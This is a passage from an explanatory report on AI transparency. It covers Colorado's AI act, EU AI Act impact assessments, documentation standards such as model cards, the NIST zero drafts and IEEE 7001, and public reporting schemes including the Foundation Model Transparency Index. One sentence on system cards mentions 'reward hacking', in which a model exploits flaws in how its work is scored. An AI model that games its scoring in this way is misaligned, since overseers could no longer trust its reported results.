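Colorado has also removed the defence for companies that followed a framework, so a vendor that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 to qualify for it has lost that benefit. The statute mentions neither NIST nor ISO, and it states twice that complying with the act does not excuse a breach of other laws. Companies do get a chance to correct mistakes, whether or not they followed a framework. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, he must send a notice and wait 60 days before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This right expires at the start of 2030.

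Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on correction, human review and the notices given after a rejection. He published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October, when the rules were not yet final. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and Crenshaw objected that this statement was not binding. Technology and banking groups also complained about the timetable,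 according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI's lawsuit was still pending in early October and enforcement was still suspended. In May, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that the case could delay the new act. But xAI sued over the 2024 act, and it is unclear how much of the case can survive that act's repeal.

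### ISO/IEC 42005 compared with Article 27

If the vendor has already written an ISO/IEC 42005 assessment of its tool, the city council can use it for Article 27 up to a point, because the AI Act lets a deployer rely on a provider's existing assessment in similar cases. The middle column uses the subjects in clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42005.

| Article 27 | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42005 | What the council would still need to add |
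|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | System description, purpose, intended uses and deployment environment | The steps its own recruiters follow |
| (b) Period and frequency | No separate subject | Start date, end date and number of vacancies |
| (c) People affected | Interested parties | The groups among its own applicants |
| (d) Risks of harm | Benefits and harms; failures and foreseeable misuse | The risks to each of those groups, in light of the provider's instructions |
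| (e) Human oversight | Measures | Who can overrule a ranking, and when |
| (f) Response | Measures | The managers responsible and a complaints procedure |
| Notice to the authority | None | The results and the completed template |

The vendor's work on affected people and harms is the most reusable part, and the council could add the missing dates in a few minutes. The descriptions of oversight and complaints need more care. The vendor can recommend that recruiters read a sample of low-ranked CVs, but it cannot know whether the council has enough recruiters to do it.

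The largest gap between an ISO/IEC 42005 assessment and an assessment of fundamental rights is legal. The ISO/IEC 42005 assessment describes harms and benefits, so an assessor might record that 60 people lost an interview and 20,000 received a faster reply, and conclude that the tool does more good than harm. A fundamental rights assessment must establish which right the tool affects and whether the law permits the interference. Some long illnesses count as disabilities in EU equality law, and unlawful discrimination against people who have had them remains unlawful even if everyone else gets a faster reply.

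*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for this kind of analysis. It was written for EU-funded researchers and is not official guidance on the Act. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates likelihood and severity for each right separately on a four-level scale, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. At the council, a very high risk of discrimination would therefore stay visible even if the risk to privacy were low. This avoids part of the problem of choosing a formula under HUDERIA.

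The opening paragraph of Article 27 requires an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights, but the six elements the assessment must contain refer only to "risks of harm" and do not require the deployer to name a single right. How much legal reasoning deployers provide may therefore depend on the questions in the final template.

In other respects, the standard covers more than the law. Clause 6 includes data quality, algorithms, benefits and foreseeable misuse, none of which is a separate element of Article 27. Misuse is the most important addition here because element (a) describes only use in line with the intended purpose. The vendor's assessment may already have predicted that recruiters would reject low-ranked applicants without reading their applications, but a council that wrote only what element (a) requires could have missed this risk.

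## Standards for documenting data, models and systems

The city council can assess the risk to applicants over 55 only if the vendor tells it how few of them were in the vendor's data. The vendor in turn relies on what the developer of its language model has written down. A documentation standard sets out what such a document should contain. It can settle several matters:

- **Fields.** These are the headings an author fills in, such as "intended use" or "training data".
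- **Level of detail.** "We tested for bias" and a table of shortlisting rates by age could both go under "evaluation", so a standard has to ask for the table if it wants one.
- **Reader.** A recruiter needs to know what a score means, while an engineer needs to know which version of the model produced it.
- **Updating.** A document written for version 1 can mislead people who use version 3.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

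The best-known formats began as research proposals. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, with questions under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. A datasheet for the vendor's 300,000 past applications could give the number of applicants over 55 under composition and, under collection process, state whether applicants knew that a software company would reuse their CVs.

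Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 to describe trained models. A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Factors are the groups and conditions that may affect performance. If the vendor of a model that screens applicants lists age as a factor, the quantitative analyses should give separate results for older and younger applicants.

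Many similar formats followed. *MetaGAI* (2026) describes data cards, a 2022 proposal that covers where data came from, how they were collected and how representative they are. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) also lists data statements, dataset nutrition labels and fact sheets, and notes that some formats for documenting data include more explicit ethical questions than model cards do.

Large AI developers now publish system cards, which are meant to describe a model as people will use it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the model fail. Anthropic's documents for Claude 4.5 covered the model's welfare and "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is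 scored. Meta's documents for Llama 4 gave more attention to the model's environmental footprint.

Despite their name, most system cards concentrate on the model, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). They leave out surrounding components and controls, such as logins, activity logs and limits on use, and only a few record failures and fixes after release. The surrounding components matter a great deal for the CV-sorting tool, because applicants can lose interviews if the recruiter's screen hides everyone who scores below 60, and no model card would mention that display setting.

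### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems, which include robots and software such as loan recommendation systems. IEEE published it in March 2022 and offers the PDF for free (IEEE, 2022). According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard defines five levels for each of five groups: users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings.

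In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft that preceded the standard. The draft's scale starts at 0, for no transparency. The table summarises their shortened definitions for two of the groups. They wrote these definitions with robots in mind.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
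| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions, with dates and times |
| 3 | The robot can explain why it has just done something | The log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if…?" | The log also gives the reasons for those decisions |
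| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log |

Suppose the CV-sorting tool comes with a manual and has a button that explains why a CV ranked low. It also saves every CV, every command from a recruiter and every ranked list, with dates and times, in the vendor's own format. The tool would reach levels 1 and 3 for users, because a designer can skip a level for this group. It would stop at level 2 for investigators, because their levels are cumulative. Someone investigating why 60 applicants with a past illness ranked low could reconstruct what the tool did but not why. The button would not help them unless the tool had also saved its explanations.

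In this scheme, the applicants are closest to the general public. Level 1 for that group requires a system to identify itself as autonomous at the start of any interaction. The groups are independent, so a tool can be very transparent to recruiters without applicants knowing it exists.

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a vendor that supplied only a manual could call its tool compliant. Winfield and colleagues consider such a claim misleading and want organisations to report the level for each group.

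An assessor checks whether each feature is present, which is easier than checking whether the system's explanations are true. The draft requires honest information, but Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are hard to explain. They also cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. For example, a recruiter who gets a fluent explanation for every low ranking may read fewer of the CVs.

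### The ISO/IEC 12792 taxonomy

ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information that an organisation could disclose about an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) came out in November 2025, and the ISO/IEC text is also a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025. The final draft from ISO/IEC arranges the information at four levels:

| Level | Main subjects | Example for the CV-sorting tool |
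|---|---|---|
| Context | Society and the environment | Effects on older people looking for work |
| System | Organisational processes, where the system applies, technical characteristics, access to its internal elements, quality and performance | The score below which the screen hides a CV |
| Model | Use, technical characteristics, data used, functional correctness | How often the model misreads a job title |
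| Dataset | Origin, properties, purposes, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance | The share of applications from people over 55 |

The standard gives buyers and sellers a shared vocabulary. An employer could require in its purchase terms that the vendor describe "data biases and limitations", and both sides could look up what that covers. The final draft also discusses how readers' needs vary and what may limit disclosure. ISO/IEC intend the taxonomy as a basis for more specific standards, such as those for a single industry.

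The published abstract describes the standard as an aid for identifying what readers need to know, so a vendor's statement that it "uses" the standard gives an employer little to check. The same is true of ISO/IEC 42005.

### NIST's zero drafts

A "zero draft" is a text that NIST writes and offers to a standards body as a starting point. NIST began its zero drafts project in March 2025 to speed up AI standards and to gather views from people who rarely take part in standards committees. It chose testing and the documentation of datasets and models as the pilot's subjects.

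The documentation draft is at an early stage. NIST released an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (NIST, 2025), in September 2025. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a full draft, followed in July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September and described the next revision as "possibly final". It will submit the finished text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, SC 42 will begin its usual rounds of drafting and voting, during which other countries can change the text.

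The draft contains a dataset template with seven main fields and a model template with eight. Anyone can write a profile that makes a template stricter or more detailed for a particular setting, and the draft supplies default profiles for general use.

| Field | Dataset template | Model template | Default profile for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required |
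| Intended use | Optional | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | No such field | No such field |
| Design | No such field | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | No such field | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Optional | Recommended |
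| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

A document that only identifies a model would conform to the basic template. The default profile adds a short description, a version number for the document and usually the licence, but a model card could still conform without any test results. The profile recommends disclosing limitations that users might not notice, but a vendor whose tests show that its model ranks older applicants lower could omit that finding and still claim conformity.

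The default profile for datasets is stricter. It requires information on a dataset's composition and, if the dataset has a defined purpose, on its quality and suitability for that purpose. It also requires a risk analysis if someone has publicly traced harm to the dataset or a similar one. In the equivalent case, the profile for models only recommends a risk analysis.

Amironesei and Dunietz kept the templates loose to suit any organisation and any kind of model. A profile of the template for hiring, for example, could require organisations to report shortlisting rates by age and sex. Anyone who claims conformity has to name the basic template or a particular profile, so a buyer can at least find out which requirements the claim covers, though there may be few.

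The draft advises organisations to write documentation throughout a model's life and to ensure that any document they present as current matches the model's latest version. A list of changes since release is optional in the default profiles.

The templates do not cover AI systems as a whole. They define a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes filters on its output and, for the CV-sorting tool, the recruiter's screen. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The July draft still excludes systems because NIST considers practices for documenting them less mature. ISO/IEC 12792 already has headings for systems, which later drafters could build on.

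### How completely developers fill in the documents

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest recent study. It covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A software tool converted the information on each model's page into a structured record called an AI bill of materials.

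| Information | Share of records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0.00% |

Some of these figures are probably too low, because the tool can miss information that a human reader would find. It found no stated purpose for any of 97,940 models, which is hard to believe, particularly as Mamirov and colleagues found statements about out-of-scope uses in roughly 60 of the 100 Hugging Face cards they examined. The low percentages are therefore best read as minimums.

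Comparisons within the sample are more reliable, because the same tool processed every page. Records included technical limitations for 49% of models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, but only 7% of models with neither. This does not prove that writing a paper makes developers document their models better, since careful developers may do both.

Mamirov and colleagues got much higher figures from their 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% bias and fairness, often superficially, and only about 20% addressed interpretability. Their 65% for safety is probably higher than the larger study's 9.76% at least partly because they used a far smaller sample and counted brief mentions. In both studies, basic technical or licensing facts were much more common than information about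 safety. *MetaGAI* reports that an older analysis of 32,000 cards also found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

Leading developers did better in a separate test of 50 models by Mamirov and colleagues, which drew on the AI Act's documentation list and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. An automated search collected public documents about each model, and three language models voted on whether each subject was detailed, mentioned or absent. The test cost less than $3 in total. Companies such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Providers lost the most points for missing information on deception, hallucinations and child safety. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure how much a company wrote, so a detailed but false account of a safety test could earn full marks.

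The tests behind published results are also poorly documented. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected public results from 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and measured how much of the expected information accompanied them. The median was 10.7%. The collection over-represents English-language tests and very large models, so the figure may not hold for other tests and models. When test conditions aren't reported, a buyer can't tell whether one model beat another because it was better or because its developer ran the test differently.

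### Trade secrets and misuse

Developers have some good reasons to leave information out. Mamirov and colleagues note that details of training methods and data can help competitors. Amironesei and Dunietz add that evaluation results can help attackers as well as buyers, and that a thorough description of a dataset can expose people whose information it contains. Winfield and colleagues point out that secrecy is often a first line of defence in security.

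These reasons apply to some fields much more than to others. If the vendor published the phrases that raise an applicant's score, applicants would paste them into their CVs and the rankings would get worse. Publishing shortlisting rates by age would not help applicants raise their scores. It might embarrass the vendor, but that is a poor reason to withhold figures about people's chances of getting a job.

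Amironesei and Dunietz suggest writing different versions of the documentation for different readers. Multiple versions take more work to maintain, and any of them can go out of date. They also let the vendor decide, within legal limits, what the public sees.

If a vendor leaves the field for bias testing empty, readers cannot tell whether it never ran a test or ran one and withheld the result. A standard could easily solve this by requiring vendors to write "not tested" or "withheld". The NIST draft partly addresses the problem. Its default profile advises developers who can't disclose a training dataset to describe the characteristics that readers are likely to need.

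### Comparing one card with another

Free-text cards are hard to compare even when they are complete. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documents they analysed. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and licences under eight. An employer choosing between ten hiring tools might have to read ten long documents to compare them on a single point.

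Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 core fields in a format that software can read. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) goes further and proposes a "safety card" for models that anyone can download and modify. Developers would tick boxes to show, for example, whether they had merged the model with another and whether it can run code or browse the web. The NIST draft standardises field names but allows any mix of free text and structured values in the fields, so a buyer could find the right section quickly but still struggle to compare its contents.

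Forms made up of boxes leave little room to explain an answer, as critics of Canada's questionnaire pointed out. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) argues that no single standard can serve every reader, and that the search for one will probably favour the most powerful group, such as the people who build AI. The number of parameters in a model, for example, is of little use to a rejected applicant. End users in particular want to know how the organisation behind a system governs it, so that they can decide how far to trust it.

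That is a good argument against having only one document, but every document could still include a short set of common facts. For hiring tools, these could be shortlisting rates by age and sex, the date of the test and the number of people in it. Drafters would also have to define each measure. Otherwise, one vendor might compare all older and younger applicants while another compares only those who meet the job requirements. Both could enter correct numbers in the same field, but an employer who compared them would be misled.

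## Public reporting schemes for companies and governments

An employer can ask a vendor for documents before buying a hiring tool, but applicants and journalists lack that bargaining power. Public reporting schemes could help them, because organisations answer a standard set of questions about their AI and publish the answers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs one such scheme, and the UK government runs another for its own departments. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose.

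### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists the code's 11 actions, which include identifying risks, monitoring systems for vulnerabilities after release and reporting publicly. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor who follows the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025 and publishes the completed reports on its website.

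The first version had 39 questions under seven themes.

| Theme | What the CV-sorting vendor might report |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | It tests for bias before each release |
| Risk management and information security | It encrypts applicants' CVs |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | It publishes a guide to the tool's limits |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | A named director handles scoring errors |
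| Content authentication and provenance | It labels its CV summaries as AI-generated |
| Research and investment in safety | It funds a university study of age bias |
| Advancing human and global interests | It gives job centres free access |

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it is simpler for small firms, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role.

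The first round produced 25 reports, including ones from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a Korean preparatory school. By late November 2026, the OECD had published 35 more, some from organisations that had reported before. Meta helped to shape the framework but has no report on the list. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use version 2.0, but fewer than half had a new report online six months later. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those without one.

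The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. A vendor of CV-sorting software could claim to run monthly bias tests, and the OECD would publish the claim without asking for evidence.

The OECD (2025) announced that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", but the developers' reports show only that they say so. *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports. Many organisations described red teaming, and larger technology firms used more advanced evaluation methods. Consumer-facing companies published model or system cards, while firms that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Larger firms were piloting watermarks and similar ways to trace AI-generated content, but few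 organisations had adopted them.

Outside researchers were more critical. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, read 24 reports from the first round, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused mainly on specific models, so readers often could not compare the reports directly.

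Many questions were essentially "Does your organization do X?", so a company could answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining what the policy did. Most reports did not clearly separate existing practices from plans. If a vendor wrote that it was "committed to regular bias testing", a reader could not tell whether testing had begun. Few reports gave figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some developers of large models, despite having the staff to answer in detail, gave short answers and linked to their own documents, which can change after the report comes out.

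Version 2.0 should reduce the confusion about roles, but not the lack of verification.

### The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The UK government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. It is a government template, not a standard issued by a standards body. Public bodies fill it in for each algorithmic tool, a deliberately broad term that covers AI and other complex algorithms.

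The template has two tiers, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Tier 1 is a plain-language summary for the public, and Tier 2 gives details for experts. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that records cover a tool's data, underlying technology, risk management and the role of trained staff. If a government department used the CV-sorting tool, applicants could learn from Tier 1 that software ranks their applications and why. Tier 2 could describe the 300,000 past applications behind the rankings and explain what recruiters do with a low score.

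Central government departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers) must publish records. OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* dates the obligation to 2025. A separate policy sets out which tools are in scope and which are exempt. Councils and police forces can take part voluntarily, but few do. The search page for the government's *Algorithmic transparency records* lists nine councils and two police organisations.

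The collection grew slowly at first. Pilots in 2022 produced six records, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised slow progress on transparency, noting that only 33 records were online that January. By April 2026 there were 125.

The British government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the in-scope tools it had identified in its departments as of March 2025, and it did so. The promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies, or tools that a department had overlooked or began using after March. The 125 records are therefore not a full list of the algorithms in British government, and an applicant cannot conclude from a missing record that no software was involved.

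### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored the companies that develop foundation models, also called general-purpose AI models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covers 13 companies and their leading models of early to mid-2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

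The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. For example, a company earns a point for disclosing the energy it used to build the model. Thirty-four cover the resources behind a model, including data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, then settled the rest by discussion. Companies could contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

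A company can earn a point without disclosing the fact in question if it states that it lacks the information and names whoever holds it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who prepared the report | Signed the EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company | Yes |
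| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company | No |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers | Yes |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers | No |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company | No |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers | No |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers | Yes |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers | No |
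| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers | In part |

Companies disclosed much more about their rules for users than about what went into their models or what happened after release.

| Subject | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, including energy and water | 26% |
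| Who uses the model, and its benefits | 29% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release of the model | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Wan and colleagues suggest commercial reasons for some of the gaps. Details of training data could help copyright holders who are suing AI companies, and details of computing power could help competitors. These reasons cannot explain the whole pattern, because IBM earned every point for resources while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

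The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. The drop overstates the decline in transparency because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter, and the set of companies also changed. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some no longer disclosed information they had previously given. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

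Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, while the others averaged 25. Those that prepared reports could reveal facts that no outsider would have found, but companies willing to write a report may also be more open in general. The gap is still large (47 to 25) when IBM is excluded.

The result for the EU's code of practice is much weaker. Signatories, including xAI, averaged 45 points and non-signatories 34, but without IBM the signatories' average drops to 38. Wan and colleagues do not think the code caused the difference, since the code came out midway through their work. One leader of the Index also helped write the code.

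The Index gives another reason to be cautious about the test results that companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed evaluations of their models' capabilities, but none adequately disclosed "train-test overlap", the extent to which the test questions also appeared in the training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without being able to solve new ones. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests.

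The 2025 edition, published that December, is the latest. Every frontier AI company in the table has since released newer models, so the scores are a poor guide to what those companies disclose today.

### Does disclosure improve conduct?

Supporters of public reporting hope that it will make organisations behave better as well as inform the public. Their argument has four premises:

1. The organisation publishes the information.
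2. The information is true.
3. Someone can use it.
4. The organisation changes its conduct as a result.

Suppose the CV-sorting tool shortlists qualified applicants over 55 at half the rate of younger ones. For disclosure to help older applicants, the vendor has to publish accurate rates. An employer, journalist or regulator then has to notice the gap and put pressure on the vendor, and the vendor has to fix the tool rather than stop publishing the rates.

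Publication is more reliable when it is compulsory. The number of British records almost quadrupled in the 15 months after January 2025, as the government enforced its requirement on departments. Companies can decline to take part in the voluntary schemes. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report for the Index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. Microsoft has filed two Hiroshima reports, so it does not object to all public reporting, but it may prefer a questionnaire that lets it choose the level of detail over one that is scored.

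None of the three schemes does much to check that the information is true. British departments describe their own tools, and the OECD publishes whatever it receives. The Index's researchers judge whether a statement answers the question, but they cannot inspect a company's data centre to confirm its energy use. Vague statements are probably a bigger problem than outright lies. They are safer for a company, since an exposed lie would embarrass it more than silence, and the first Hiroshima reports contain many of them. The best remedy within a reporting scheme is to publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat a test, as IBM did.

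Whether anyone can **use** the information depends on who it is for. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want companies to decide what to publish by asking who will read it and what decisions it could inform. Their example is Anthropic's reports on people who misuse its models, which governments, security teams and other developers can use to stop similar threats. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope counts it among his clients.)

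The Hiroshima reports are written for different audiences. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Some had written for international bodies, and others for national regulators, business customers, the general public or their own colleagues. Ema and her co-authors propose that each report begin by naming its intended readers. That would be an easy improvement, but a regulator would still not find the technical details in a report written for job-seeking students.

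Business customers are the readers most likely to act on a disclosure, because they choose between suppliers and bear some of the risk. This may be why the four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

Members of the public have a harder time finding and understanding these disclosures. The British scheme at least gives them a plain summary and a single searchable site. In Australia, where government agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were hard to locate or gave little information. Even a good website helps only people who think to look, and a job applicant who does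 not know that software ranked her CV has no reason to search for a record of it.

The evidence is weakest on whether organisations change their conduct. The Index has changed what some companies disclose. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft, even though they had promised the US government to protect them. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index disclosed their measures, and some did so for the first time in response to the Index. This doesn't necessarily mean that their models are better protected, since a company can earn the point by accurately describing security it has had for years.

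Preparing a report can also change how an organisation works, even before anyone reads it. Several participants in the Hiroshima scheme told the OECD that the work had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This is plausible, because someone who has to describe how the company responds to incidents will notice if it has no process for doing so. But the evidence comes from organisations that volunteered, and nobody measured whether their systems became safer.

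Public pressure can work quickly when harm is visible. In 2020, an algorithm estimated grades for British students who could not sit their exams because of the pandemic, and it favoured those at private schools. The government abandoned the grades in England within days of protests. Thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them. Rejected job applicants rarely know one another, so a pattern may stay hidden unless someone publishes the figures. This is a strong argument for disclosing shortlisting rates, but the exam case does not show that a published record would have led to the same response.

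Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on an outside review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Several of the largest developers had published Hiroshima reports by then. Disclosure evidently does not prevent such retreats, though it may make them easier to detect.

Rankings could increase the pressure on companies, and participants in the Hiroshima scheme strongly oppose them. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo, some objected that it would discourage organisations from taking part. The OECD also reports a concern that rankings could penalise honesty. A vendor that reports four scoring errors looks worse than one that reports none, even if the second never checked for errors.

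This is a good objection to ranking companies by the number of problems they admit. It is much weaker against scoring how fully they answer, as the Index does, because the vendor that reported its four errors would then score higher. Companies might still refuse to take part, and the Index's falling response rate suggests many would. But the vendor has little to gain from writing a thorough report if readers cannot tell it from an empty one.

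## Laws that require disclosure

The OECD's questionnaire is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act and several US state laws require organisations to disclose facts about their AI to particular recipients. Under the AI Act, a regulator will be able to demand the CV-sorting vendor's signed test reports, while a rejected applicant can only ask the employer what part the tool played in the decision.

The table lists the Act's main disclosure duties and the changes the European Union made to them in July 2026. For high-risk systems, it gives the date that applies to hiring tools.

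| Recipient | What they receive | Article | Applies from | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Technical documentation | 11 and Annex IV | 2 December 2027 | Simplified form for smaller firms |
| Authorities | Reports of serious incidents | 73 | In practice, 2 December 2027 | Some reports go to the EU's AI Office |
| Customers | Instructions for use | 13 | 2 December 2027 | None |
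| Firms building on a general-purpose model | Information about the model | 53 | 2 August 2025 | None, but a related article is stricter |
| People who meet AI or its output | Notices and labels | 50 | 2 August 2026 | Four more months for older systems to mark their output |
| Public | Entries in an EU database | 49 and 71 | In practice, 2 December 2027 | Shorter entries for some systems |
| Public | Summary of a model's training content | 53 | 2 August 2025 | None |

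### Technical documentation for authorities

Before selling its tool, the vendor must write technical documentation showing that the tool meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It has to keep the file for ten years after the tool goes on the market and hand it over if an authority makes a reasoned request. Annex IV sets out the contents, which include:

- the tool's purpose, versions and main design choices, including what its designers wanted it to optimise;
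- datasheets on the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data;
- measures of accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, with test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed;
- the tool's accuracy for the particular groups on whom employers will use it;
- the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale;
- the harmonised standards that the vendor applied, or what it did instead.

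This is far more demanding than NIST's draft template for models, which a developer can follow without reporting any test results. But few people will see the file, because the vendor does not have to publish it or give it to employers.

The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized firms, and "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750 staff, provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The Commission must write the form, and the outside bodies that check some high-risk systems must accept it. How much detail regulators lose will depend on the form. A small vendor can affect as many applicants as a large one, so a form that replaced test reports with a tick-box would leave out too much.

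A rejected applicant cannot demand the technical documentation, but a public body that protects fundamental rights can obtain it if needed for its work. Since the amendment, the body requests the documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the vendor if necessary. An equality body that received complaints from older applicants could therefore read the vendor's bias tests.

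### Information for customers

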